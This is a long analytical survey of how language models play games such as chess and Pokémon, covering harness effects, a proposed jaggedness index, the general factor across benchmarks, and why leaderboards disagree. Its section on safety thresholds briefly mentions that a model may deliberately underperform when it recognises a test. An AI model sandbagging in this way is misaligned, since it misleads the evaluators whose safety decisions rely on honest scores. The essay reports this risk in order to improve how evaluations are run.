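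Long games remain difficult for language models. lmgame-Bench, a collection of video games for testing language models, also found that they play poorly over long horizons. A few months before October 2026, models could barely win Slay the Spire, the game that METR's model had tried to rebuild. By October, the best models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting but no more than 20% at the hardest.

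### Pokémon and the harness

Pokémon became a popular showcase for language models in 2025. The player explores a large world, trains creatures and fights battles, which takes thousands of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May. AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026) adds that the model took far longer than a person would, made strange repetitive mistakes and relied on custom software.

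That software did some of the playing. Togelius and colleagues note that successes of this kind often depend on tools built for the particular game, which interpret the screen, manage the model's memory and carry out its actions. When researchers remove the tools, performance drops sharply. At least one of the functions these tools handle, memory, was among the things models did worst at in AI GameStore.

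The public Pokémon runs don't show how much of the success is due to the model. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 all played in 2025, but with different versions of the game, harnesses and criteria for success. Paper Notes' *The PokeAgent Challenge* concludes that nobody can meaningfully compare them. If GPT-5 got further than Claude, the reason could be better planning or a better set of tools.

Help from a harness doesn't always make a success less impressive. The Provider Adapter in ARC-AGI-3 contains no information about any particular game and only lets Astra keep its own reasoning. By contrast, software that gives a model its location in Pokémon solves part of the game for it. In a third set-up, Astra could run code and wrote its own tools, including programs to find routes through a maze and predict guards' movements. Those tools were specific to one game, but Astra built them after encountering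 it.

### What "narrow and rule-bound" has to mean

In the AI GameStore games, a program enforces every rule and keeps score, a session lasts two minutes, and the player has only a few keys to choose from. The models of 2025 still did very badly, so clear rules, few actions and a checkable result are not enough to make a game easy for a language model.

For those models, the claim holds only under further conditions, which have more to do with the model's input than with the game itself. The model has to know the rules already, from training or from the prompt. It has to receive the position in a form it reads well, and the harness has to preserve any information the model will need later. The game also has to wait while the model thinks. Chess in PGN meets all of these conditions. The tasks that Świechowski and colleagues set also meet them, which helps explain why 2025 models did well on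 those tasks and so badly in AI GameStore.

Even then, the model may follow the rules without playing well, as some chess models do. To play well, it also needs something such as a large collection of recorded games, practice with a reward that can be checked, or enough reasoning to search ahead.

The best models of late 2026 need fewer of these conditions. Astra can work out unstated rules, and several models now improve with practice at an obscure board game. For these models, "narrow" can include an unfamiliar game if it is self-contained, waits for each move and comes with a harness that lets them remember. Many smaller models still fail at such games, including some that solve static puzzles almost perfectly.

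## How jaggedness is measured and whether it explains anything

### Where the term comes from

A model that can write a game but not play it is a typical case of jaggedness, a term first applied to office work. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants. According to Gans (2026) in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The researchers called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and Ethan Mollick, one of the consultant study's researchers, replied by pointing to the earlier phrase. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, concludes that the consultant study probably inspired Karpathy.

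The term has since taken on broader meanings. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses it for uneven performance on almost identical problems. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant fact that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other uses, including for larger models that do worse than smaller ones and for accuracy that falls when a model reasons for longer.

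Mollick now writes of "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In April 2025 he applied the phrase to o3 and Gemini 2.5, which he called superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted in Willison, 2025). He used it again in November 2026, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. There he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and says Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" that.

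The gaps he describes are no longer simple errors. He asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game with bells to ring. When he asked for original research, it produced a clever study that ran to 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable fixed each fault in the course within minutes once it was pointed out, but found none of them on its own. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes Mollick as wondering how long this phase will last.

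### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on the unevenness. The team, at Google DeepMind, first measures how far a model's score on each task lies from the human average:

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

Extreme values are clipped at a limit such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The index J is the standard deviation of these values across the tasks:

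J = √(average of (z − mean z)²)

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0. The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of static visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
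| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

The mean z for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 0.49, with one value 1.50 above the mean and the other 1.50 below it, so its index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is 1.38 and the index is 0.91. With two tasks, the index is always half the difference between the two values, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 means only that Gemini improved more on the visual puzzles than in mathematics, where it had less room to improve.

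Adding a third task can reverse the trend. Suppose both models get the same z on that task:

| z on a third task | J for Gemini 2.5 Pro | J for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No third task | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| −3 | 2.05 | 2.19 |

If the third task were a video game that both models played terribly, the newer model would be the more jagged of the two, because it has moved further ahead of people on the other tasks. Morris and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration of the method, and the example is too small to show whether models are becoming less jagged.

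The two human baselines also come from different groups, strong students for mathematics and a more general group for the visual puzzles. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 if they were compared with typical adults. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would then be about 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro's about 1.3.

Because of clipping, a model more than three standard deviations above the human mean on every task would have an index of 0, even if it were vastly better at chess than at conversation. The index also doesn't show which tasks a model is better at, so a model with a z of 2 in chess and −1 in conversation gets 1.5, as does a model with those values swapped. The *jaggedness profile*, which lists the z value for each task, does show this. Conversation is hard to include in either the index or the profile, because a z value requires a score on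 which people have a known mean and spread.

### How uneven people look

Nobody is equally good at everything, so each person has a jaggedness index too. Suppose people's scores on two tests are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5. The difference between a person's two z values then has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91 requires a difference of about 1.8, and about 7% of people would have a difference at least that large. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index of 1.50 requires a difference of 3, which about 0.3% of people would reach. Under these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's two scores are uneven for a person but well within the human range, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be rare.

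The average person has an index of exactly 0 because the formula uses that person as its standard. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, calling jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept. If the average model were the standard instead, and scores varied as much among models as among people, each difference between the average person and the average model would keep its size and change its sign. The standard deviation would stay the same, so the average person would have the same index as the average model has now. People pick up an unfamiliar video game within minutes and remember it the next day, but most speak only one or two languages and cannot write a working program.

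The human standard is still useful because people rely on their experience of other people when deciding what to trust a model with. Someone who can do competition mathematics can almost certainly do a sum about kiwis. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such expectations are badly wrong for AI systems because they lack some of the abilities behind human performance. The danger comes from the mismatch between a model's abilities and what its users expect, and two models with equally uneven abilities can differ greatly in how well they match those expectations.

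### Whether skill at games is a separate ability

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) compares how well models play games with their results on mathematics, coding and language tests. If game play were largely separate from other abilities, those results would not predict it. The paper tests 13 models on six games, including Tetris, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. With a harness that described the screen in text and kept a memory of the game, 86.7% of runs beat random play. Without a harness, 40% of the runs by models that accept images did no better than random play.

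The researchers then ranked eight of the models on the games and on 20 established benchmarks. Sokoban rankings correlated strongly with mathematics and coding rankings, Candy Crush rankings with coding rankings, and Ace Attorney rankings with those on a language test. Rankings on Tetris and the number puzzle 2048 correlated with those on pattern recognition tests. This suggests that each game draws on a different mix of abilities that other tests also measure. Kolasani and colleagues likewise found a moderate correlation between results in LLM CHESS and a coding benchmark.

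A rank correlation across only eight models has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and with this many comparisons several will reach that level by luck. The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from five groups of benchmarks. The predictions for Sokoban had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ranking, but the formula has six adjustable numbers and only eight models to fit, so a close match is easy to get. For 2048, the correlation was only 0.25. The paper nevertheless lists 2048 among the games that depend mainly on mathematics and coding, even though its formula for 2048 gives coding no weight.

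### Training on one game and testing on other tasks

Training provides a stronger test than correlation because researchers can change a model's skill at one game and see what else changes. *LMGAME-BENCH* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris. The table gives the model's scores before and after training.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
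|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, six-by-six board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on either game improved the model's performance on the other game, on WebShop and on some versions of Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. It did not improve arithmetic, where the model had little room to improve, and coding scores fell. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that the skills did not carry over to coding, but a drop from 25.0 to 17.5 may mean that game training did some harm.

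The Blocksworld results suggest that the model may have become better at reading positions on a grid rather than at planning in general. Stacking the blocks takes the same planning whether the puzzle is written in sentences or shown as a layout, yet the model improved greatly only on the layouts. Better grid reading can't explain the gain in WebShop, which has no grid. But WebShop requires a series of actions in a fixed format, which the model had also practised.

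A talk on Hu, Huo and colleagues' *Lmgame Bench* covers this problem of format. Asking the model to mark its reasoning with special tags changed its scores considerably even before training. The trained models still beat the untrained one with and without tags on some tasks, including two-dimensional Blocksworld, so format did not fully explain the improvement. According to the talk, training on school arithmetic improved performance on Tetris, although training on Tetris had not improved arithmetic. Training on a mixture of games and arithmetic improved performance on every task, but by less than training on each task alone.

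Other researchers report wider transfer. SPIRAL trained a Qwen base model on zero-sum games by *self-play*, in which a model plays against copies of itself, and concluded that this encourages reasoning. Play to Generalize trained a Qwen vision-language model on games and found improvements in geometry and in mathematics problems with pictures. Hu and colleagues point out that SPIRAL's scores for one comparison model on two mathematics tests are much lower than those published by that model's developer. If SPIRAL's testing set-up lowered scores, some of the apparent gain could come from learning the expected answer format, and a base model has more to gain in this way than an instruction-tuned one.

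In the *LMGAME-BENCH* training results, a skill learned on one grid puzzle can transfer to another, and sometimes to other kinds of tasks, but there is no sign that playing games makes a small model more capable in general.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, looks for a small number of hidden quantities that account for many test scores. If a few models do well on every test and others do badly on every test, a single factor can summarise nearly all the results. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation in standardised scores:

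share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between language-model benchmarks from different categories, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. If ten tests all correlated with each other at 0.68, the first principal component would account for 71% of the variance in their standardized scores.

Most analyses find one dominant factor in language models' test scores. Its share of the variation was 65.6% in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% with 19 models and five tests. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the usual range for people,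 so one test result predicts another better among language models than among humans.

The exceptions depend partly on the choice of tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The language modelling factor came largely from tests of how well a model predicts raw text, and none of Krakauer's five tests measures that. *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on ability profiles, cites such conflicts as a sign that researchers have not tested models on a broad enough range of tasks.

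The general factor looks stronger than it is when the data mix old and new models or include only a few models. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so mixing them produces high correlations. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, his largest factor fell from 90% to 77%. He also found a weaker factor, 64%, among models released from September 2024 onward. But that group had only four models on four tests, and even unrelated scores would typically produce a largest factor of about 60% with so few models. The general factor may be weakening, but the 64% figure is poor evidence for it.

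Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is more informative about games because its data include Balrog, a set of video games. The largest component accounted for about half the variation in scores. Balrog's weight in it was 0.27, within the range of 0.19 to 0.30 for the most heavily weighted tests. A model that does well at science questions and programming therefore tends to do well at Balrog too. A smaller second component, only borderline significant, separated models good at working with tools from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's models scored highest on this component, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

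#### How a general factor and jaggedness can both exist

Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI, which seems to contradict these analyses. Both can be right, because factor analysis compares models with one another and so misses any weakness they all share. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 3, 4 and 5 in a video game where the average person scores 50. The scores correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variation, yet all three models are extremely jagged. The jaggedness index can capture this because it compares a model with people.

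A general factor also need not reflect a single ability inside the models. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. It contrasts this with a "contingent" world, where each ability needs its own work and benchmark scores rise together because developers do all of that work at once. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. To tell them apart, Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that developers have not trained for, though outsiders rarely know what developers have trained for.

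Chess is close to such a task, and the results favour the contingent view for many models. On Krakauer's scale of general ability, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scores 58 and gpt-3.5-turbo scores 14, but the completion version of gpt-3.5-turbo played far better chess than GPT-4. Similarly, gpt-5.5 is strong at coding but played chess at the level of a random player. The results of late 2026 fit the deep view better, since GPT-6 Astra and its rivals improved at static puzzles, unfamiliar games and an obscure board game within months of one another. However, developers could have trained their models on similar games, which would produce the same improvement even if the contingent view were correct.

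### Description or explanation

Calling GPT-4 jagged restates that it converses well and plays chess badly, without explaining why. The term describes any uneven set of scores, so it would apply equally well if GPT-4 played chess well and conversed badly. An explanation has to identify a factor that would change the scores if it were different, such as the chess games in the training data, the prompt format or the presence of a checkable reward.

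Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looks for a cause in a task small enough to analyse completely. A small neural network has to predict the next board in a sequence. Each board contains four records, and each record adds a number to one of five slots. Only the first slot's total affects the hidden mode, which sets the odds for the next board. A high total switches the mode on, a low one switches it off, and one in between leaves it unchanged.

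The network's predictions were almost perfect on average, but its probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points on specially constructed sequences. Tsiokos used linear probes, like those in Karvonen's study of Chess-GPT, to see what the network had learned about the totals. A probe could read the first slot's total 97 to 98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5 to 10% of the time. The network had learned the part of the addition that its task rewarded, but only approximately, since it tended to misjudge boards whose totals were close to a cut-off.

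Giving the network better totals reduced these misjudgements by a factor of 1.3 to 17. This counts as an explanation of jaggedness because changing the suspected cause changed the failures. The explanation is incomplete, since some errors remained even with exact totals, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in large models. Bhatia's sliding-puzzle model failed in a comparable way when its puzzles were nearly solved.

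*Cognitive Dark Matter* proposes that a broader cause is missing abilities, such as *metacognition*, the monitoring and correction of one's own work. A student uses metacognition when they study harder after a poor mark to make up for a weakness. Mollick's experience with Fable fits this proposal, because the model could fix its faults but did not notice them. His experience fits Karpathy's argument about rewards just as well, since no program can check whether a website is joyless. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to improve a model's self-monitoring without rewarding taste, and see whether its taste improved.

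A profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses can be useful even when nobody knows what caused them, just as doctors can use a patient's allergies to predict a reaction without knowing how the allergies arose. Gans points out that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well, because its users can't tell where it is reliable. A profile would help those users if it predicted failures on tasks that were not used to build it, and did so better than a single score for general ability, which already predicts a good deal.

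How well a profile predicts performance depends on whether it separates the right abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was available than when it had only its own notes. A profile that gave Astra one score for "games" would miss this difference, while one that measured note-taking separately from reasoning could have predicted it. Neither profile would help predict the failure on the kiwi problem, because that failure depends on the wording of a single question and a profile averages over many questions of the same kind.

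## What the gaps mean for the reliability of capability evaluations

A model's chess rating can depend heavily on who tested it. In July 2026, Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview was rated 1149 on ChessBench.ai, which suggests a casual player, and 2178 on the leaderboard that approximates Lichess ratings, which suggests a strong club player. If both ratings were on the same scale, the lower-rated player would score about one point in 375 games against the higher-rated one. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that a third site, the AI Chess Leaderboard, rated the model 1869 in April.

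### Why the leaderboards disagree

The ChessBench.ai figures come secondhand from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that a Claude model wrote for jonathan's blog. The table lists ChessBench.ai's five top-rated models with each model's highest rating at any setting on the Lichess-scale leaderboard.

| Model | ChessBench.ai, July 2026 | Lichess-scale leaderboard, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 1149 | 2178 |
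| gpt-5.5 | 1119 | 523 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 1100 | 1889 |
| gpt-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 1015 | 2018 |

gpt-5.5 is 104 points ahead of gemini-3.5-flash on one site and about 1,500 behind it on the other. A difference in scale can't explain this reversal on its own, because converting ratings from one scale to another, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the order of the models unchanged.

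Luck alone doesn't explain the gap either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2178 comes from only 18 games, but its 95% interval runs from 1973 to 2384. At the medium reasoning setting, 60 games gave an interval of 1923 to 2152. The lowest of these bounds, 1923, is still 774 points above 1149.

The reasoning setting could greatly affect a model's rating. ChessBench.ai lists one rating per model without the setting. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, going from high to medium lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating by only 141 points, but lowered the older Gemini 3 Pro's by 1,340. A low setting might therefore explain much of Gemini's poor result on ChessBench.ai. It would not explain the result for gpt-5.5, which did better there than at any of its five settings on the Lichess-scale leaderboard.

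Illegal moves offer another clue. ChessBench.ai combines two measures of legal play into one score:

coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move

On ChessBench.ai, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 for coherence and gpt-5.5 scored 0.890. If a game lasts 40 moves and errors are independent, a model with a legal-move rate of r has a coherence of r × r^40, or r^41. Gemini's score then corresponds to a legal-move rate of about 99.5%, and gpt-5.5's to about 99.7%. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, Gemini's rate was 99.7% at the high setting, so its results on the two sites are roughly consistent. With thinking on, gpt-5.5's rate there was between 96.8% and 98.0%, so it made illegal moves around ten times as often as on ChessBench.ai. The most likely causes of this difference are the prompt and the settings.

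Forfeits can also hold down the rating of a strong player. Suppose a model loses a share f of its games through illegal moves and wins all the others. Its rating then settles at

rating = opponents' rating + 400 × log10((1 − f)/f)

Neither factor in the coherence score can exceed 1, so at most 19% of Gemini's games contained an illegal move. (*ChessBench* gives a maximum of 8.5% for "the best model", but that is gpt-5.4, which has the highest coherence score but not the highest rating.) With f at 0.19, the formula adds 252 points, so a model that won every game it didn't forfeit would be rated about 1150 against opponents averaging 900. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, where a first illegal move brings only a warning, a model with Gemini's legal-move rate would forfeit fewer than 1% of 40-move games.

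That would fit Gemini's two ratings, but it is only a possibility, because *ChessBench* doesn't give the opponents' ratings, the prompt or the rule on retries. Someone could settle this by running Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-5.5 at fixed settings in both harnesses, then swapping the prompt, the forfeit rule and the opponents one at a time.

### From a low score to a missing ability

*ChessBench* takes the low ratings as evidence that leading models can't keep an adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that adding a list of legal moves to the prompt raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But 27% of Claude's answers were still illegal, even though it could have answered legally by copying a move from the list. A poor internal model of the board can't fully explain those failures. Trouble with the instructions or the answer format is at least as likely a cause.

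Gemini's legal-move rate of 99.7% is also hard to reconcile with the claim. The Lichess-scale leaderboard gives a model the position each turn but no list of legal moves, so Gemini has to work out which moves are legal. Claude's agreement with jonathan adds little evidence for his view, because by his account Claude disputed it at first and accepted it only after repeated pushback.

A low score shows that a model did badly with one harness. If ability means the best a model can do with any reasonable harness, a single score is a lower bound on ability, and how close it comes depends on how well the harness elicits that ability. Kolasani and colleagues tried nine changes to the standard LLM CHESS harness, including a plain-text board and letting the model play White. All nine raised o4-mini's score against the random opponent, from 73.3% to between 76.7% and 96.7%. By the Elo formula, the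 largest gain is worth about 400 rating points, but this conversion is rough because the top score was 29 points from 30 games and a perfect score would have no finite rating.

Some scores overstate a model's capability, so they are not lower bounds on it. The model may have seen the test's answers in training, or the harness may do part of the task for it, as custom tools did in Pokémon. Trying many harnesses and reporting the best result also inflates the score. Suppose a model's true score is 70% in each of five harnesses and it plays 30 games in each. Each result has a standard error of about 8.4 percentage points, and the best of the five will average about 80%. The evaluator has to rerun the best-scoring harness on new games to get an unbiased estimate.

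Evaluators can reasonably conclude that a model lacks an ability when it still fails after the obvious obstacles are removed. In LLM CHESS, several copies of GPT-4.1-mini working together followed the protocol in every game but won none, which suggests the model is weak at chess, at least with that kind of prompt.

### From a game score to general ability

Epoch AI (2025), which runs a chess puzzle benchmark, describes the broader significance of chess as low but considers the puzzles a plausible measure of spatial reasoning and planning. The reason for caution is *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as "having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon". A test can give the same result every time and still lack construct validity for the claim people base on it.

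For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in what the benchmarks set out to measure, their tasks and their scoring, all of which weaken the resulting claims. The benchmarks include tests of safety as well as capability, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025).

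The problem arises in LLM CHESS, a carefully built test meant to measure both reasoning and instruction-following. Instruction errors decided most games among models without special training for reasoning, so their ranking mostly reflects how well they kept to the protocol. Such errors were rare among the strongest reasoning models, whose ranking reflects how well they play chess. A lead of ten percentage points is therefore much stronger evidence of better reasoning near the top of the list than near the bottom.

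Even a valid chess score is only weak evidence of any one model's other abilities, since LLM CHESS results correlate only moderately with coding results. Suppose chess and general ability correlate at 0.5 across models and both follow a normal distribution. Models that are one standard deviation above average at chess will then average half a standard deviation above in general ability, and about 28% of them will be below average. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which outplays gpt-5.5 on the Lichess-scale leaderboard, is an extreme case, but a moderate correlation leaves room for such exceptions.

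### From general ability to a game score

The correlation leaves just as much uncertainty in the other direction, so an evaluator can't infer much about a model's chess from its overall strength. Three Google models illustrate this. The first column of figures is Epoch AI's index of general capability, and the second is each model's highest rating on the Lichess-scale leaderboard.

| Model | General capability | Chess rating |
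|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 345 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.7 | 1866 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 2178 |

The two steps in general capability are almost equal, at about 4.5 points each, but chess scores rise by roughly 1,500 points over the first step and roughly 300 over the second. The models rank in the same order in both columns, so general capability does predict something here. But a straight line through the last two models would put Gemini 2.5 Pro's chess score at about 1550, when it is actually 345.

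These gaps matter when evaluators choose which models to test. Because testing everything is expensive, they may skip a specialised test for a cheap model with modest general scores. Evaluators who did this would have missed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess skill. General scores are better for predicting an average over many tasks, where unexpectedly high and low scores partly cancel out, than for ruling out one particular skill.

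### From a test in one format to use in another

The AI Chess Leaderboard ranks models separately for reasoning and for continuation. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first of 265 models in the reasoning ranking, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, was first of 214 in the continuation ranking. ChessArena, from Liu and colleagues, has four modes of play. Both include the conditions of play in what they measure, which is sensible because scores change a lot when the conditions change.

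A model can do worse in use than its evaluation score, even when that score is a lower bound on its ability. A company that puts o4-mini into a product with the standard LLM CHESS harness will get the performance the model has with that harness, even though it can do much better with another one. Ordinary users may do even worse. The models in the Oxford medical study scored highly when given full case descriptions, which was a different task from helping the participants.

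The choice of opponents is also part of an evaluation's format. Most chess ratings for language models come from games against engines, random players and other models. A person who discovers that a model mishandles some kind of position can steer games towards it, so the model might do worse against people than its rating suggests.

An evaluator therefore needs to know what the result is for, because one test can rarely measure both a model's usual performance and its best. Someone buying a model wants its usual performance in the set-up customers will use, while someone judging whether a model could be dangerous wants the best performance a determined user could get out of it.

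### Safety decisions that depend on a low score

AI companies' safety policies often set a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as help with cyberattacks, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. A score above the threshold is fairly direct evidence that the model has the capability. But because a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, a score below the threshold doesn't establish that the model lacks the capability, which is what a company assumes when it decides to do without the safeguards.

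Suppose the threshold were a score of 90% against the random chess player. In the standard harness, o4-mini scores only 73.3%, but it scores above 90% in four of the nine altered harnesses. None of the alterations required retraining or unusual expertise, so a user could easily have made them after release.

LLM CHESS has a real threshold of this kind. It describes games against a random player as a cheap way to decide which models are worth testing against an engine. DeepSeek-R1 did badly in those games, but its score nearly doubled once other models helped it with the protocol. Excluding a model that fails on protocol saves money and does little harm when a researcher is choosing models to play chess. The error would matter much more if the same test decided whether a model needed safeguards.

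The UK AI Security Institute has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. In its own guidance on elicitation, METR asks evaluators to look for spurious failures, which a modest amount of further work would probably fix, before they treat a failure as a real limit. In chess, an unreadable answer is a typical spurious failure, while leaving the queen open to capture after a page of correct analysis probably reflects a real limit. The distinction is not always clear, and a failure that looks spurious can be hard to fix. For example, modest fine-tuning did not remove the effects of a bad prompt format on gpt-3.5-turbo.

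One practical response is to add a margin to the measured score:

measured score + allowance for better elicitation < threshold

Evaluators can base the allowance on how much scores changed on similar tasks when they improved the harness. For o4-mini, it would be more than 20 percentage points. A large allowance puts many harmless models over the threshold, which is expensive for the developer, while a small one can leave dangerous models below it. The right size also depends on how much effort people who might misuse the model are likely to put in.

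The number of attempts also affects the decision. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be about 10% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who can try ten times and recognise a success would succeed about 65% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success. Running that many attempts is affordable for a short question but very expensive for a task that takes an agent a day.

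A model may also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test, and better prompts alone may not reveal this.

### Remedies and what they cost

Testing in several formats is the most direct way to address the disagreement between leaderboards. For chess, the formats could include a bare game record, a FEN string in a chat, and a set of tools. Each added format raises the cost. A game by Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting costs about $4, so 100 games in each of five formats would cost about $2,000, not counting the extra games needed to confirm the best result. An evaluator can save money by first trying each format on a few dozen single positions, then playing full games only in the formats that look promising.

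Reporting legality separately from move quality takes little extra work, because the games already contain the information. The public leaderboard for LLM CHESS does a version of this. Kolasani and colleagues explain there that one measure shows how much of the maximum game length a model completes before a protocol failure, and that a plot sets this against a win rate that ignores technical losses. The plot distinguishes a model that plays well but breaks the protocol from one that follows the protocol but plays badly. Multiplying the two kinds of information together, as the coherence score does with its two shares, loses this distinction. Separate figures still need careful interpretation, because move quality leaves out the positions where the model moved illegally.

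A random player is an easy baseline to run, and it is useful for testing weak models. It shows when a seemingly respectable score requires no skill, as with the models that drew nearly all their games against it. It can't measure how strong the best models are. o3 at its medium setting won all 30 of its games against the random player, and a perfect score is compatible with any rating above a certain level. Testing stronger models requires stronger opponents, whose ratings must be established first.

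Unfamiliar positions and rules help to separate skill from memory. Epoch AI uses a program to generate new chess positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish, and each usually takes just one request to the model. The best score by a leading model was below 40% in December 2025, and Epoch AI can produce harder positions as models improve. A puzzle takes fewer requests than a whole game, but it doesn't test whether a model can carry a plan through one. Changing the rules of chess is a stricter test of transfer, but a variant may be harder than normal chess, so a lower score is ambiguous without results from people or engines on both versions.

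Intervals show how much of a difference could be luck. Kolasani and colleagues calculate theirs from the expected score E in each game:

standard error = 1 / √(sum over games of E × (1 − E) × (ln 10 / 400)²)

Against opponents of equal strength, the expected score E is 0.5, and 30 games give a 95% interval of about ±124 points. Narrowing it to ±50 takes about 186 games, which would cost roughly $735 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting. If the model's expected score is 95%, each game provides less than a fifth as much information as a game against an equal opponent. Playing more games in the same harness would not have exposed the disagreement about Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the interval measures only random variation within one harness. The interval of 1973 to 2384 excludes the ratings from both other sites.

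The last remedy is to publish a profile instead of one number. For a chess model, it might give the legal-move rate, the quality of legal moves, and a rating for each format and reasoning setting. A summary figure such as the jaggedness index would hide these details. But dividing a fixed number of games among several ratings makes each rating less precise. With 300 games, an evaluator can measure one rating to within about 39 points, or six ratings to within about 96 points each. A profile also gives a developer more figures to choose from in its advertising, and it doesn't settle how to turn several results into one decision. For a safety threshold, the cautious rule is to act on the highest score that is reproduced in a rerun, even if the model's typical score is far lower.
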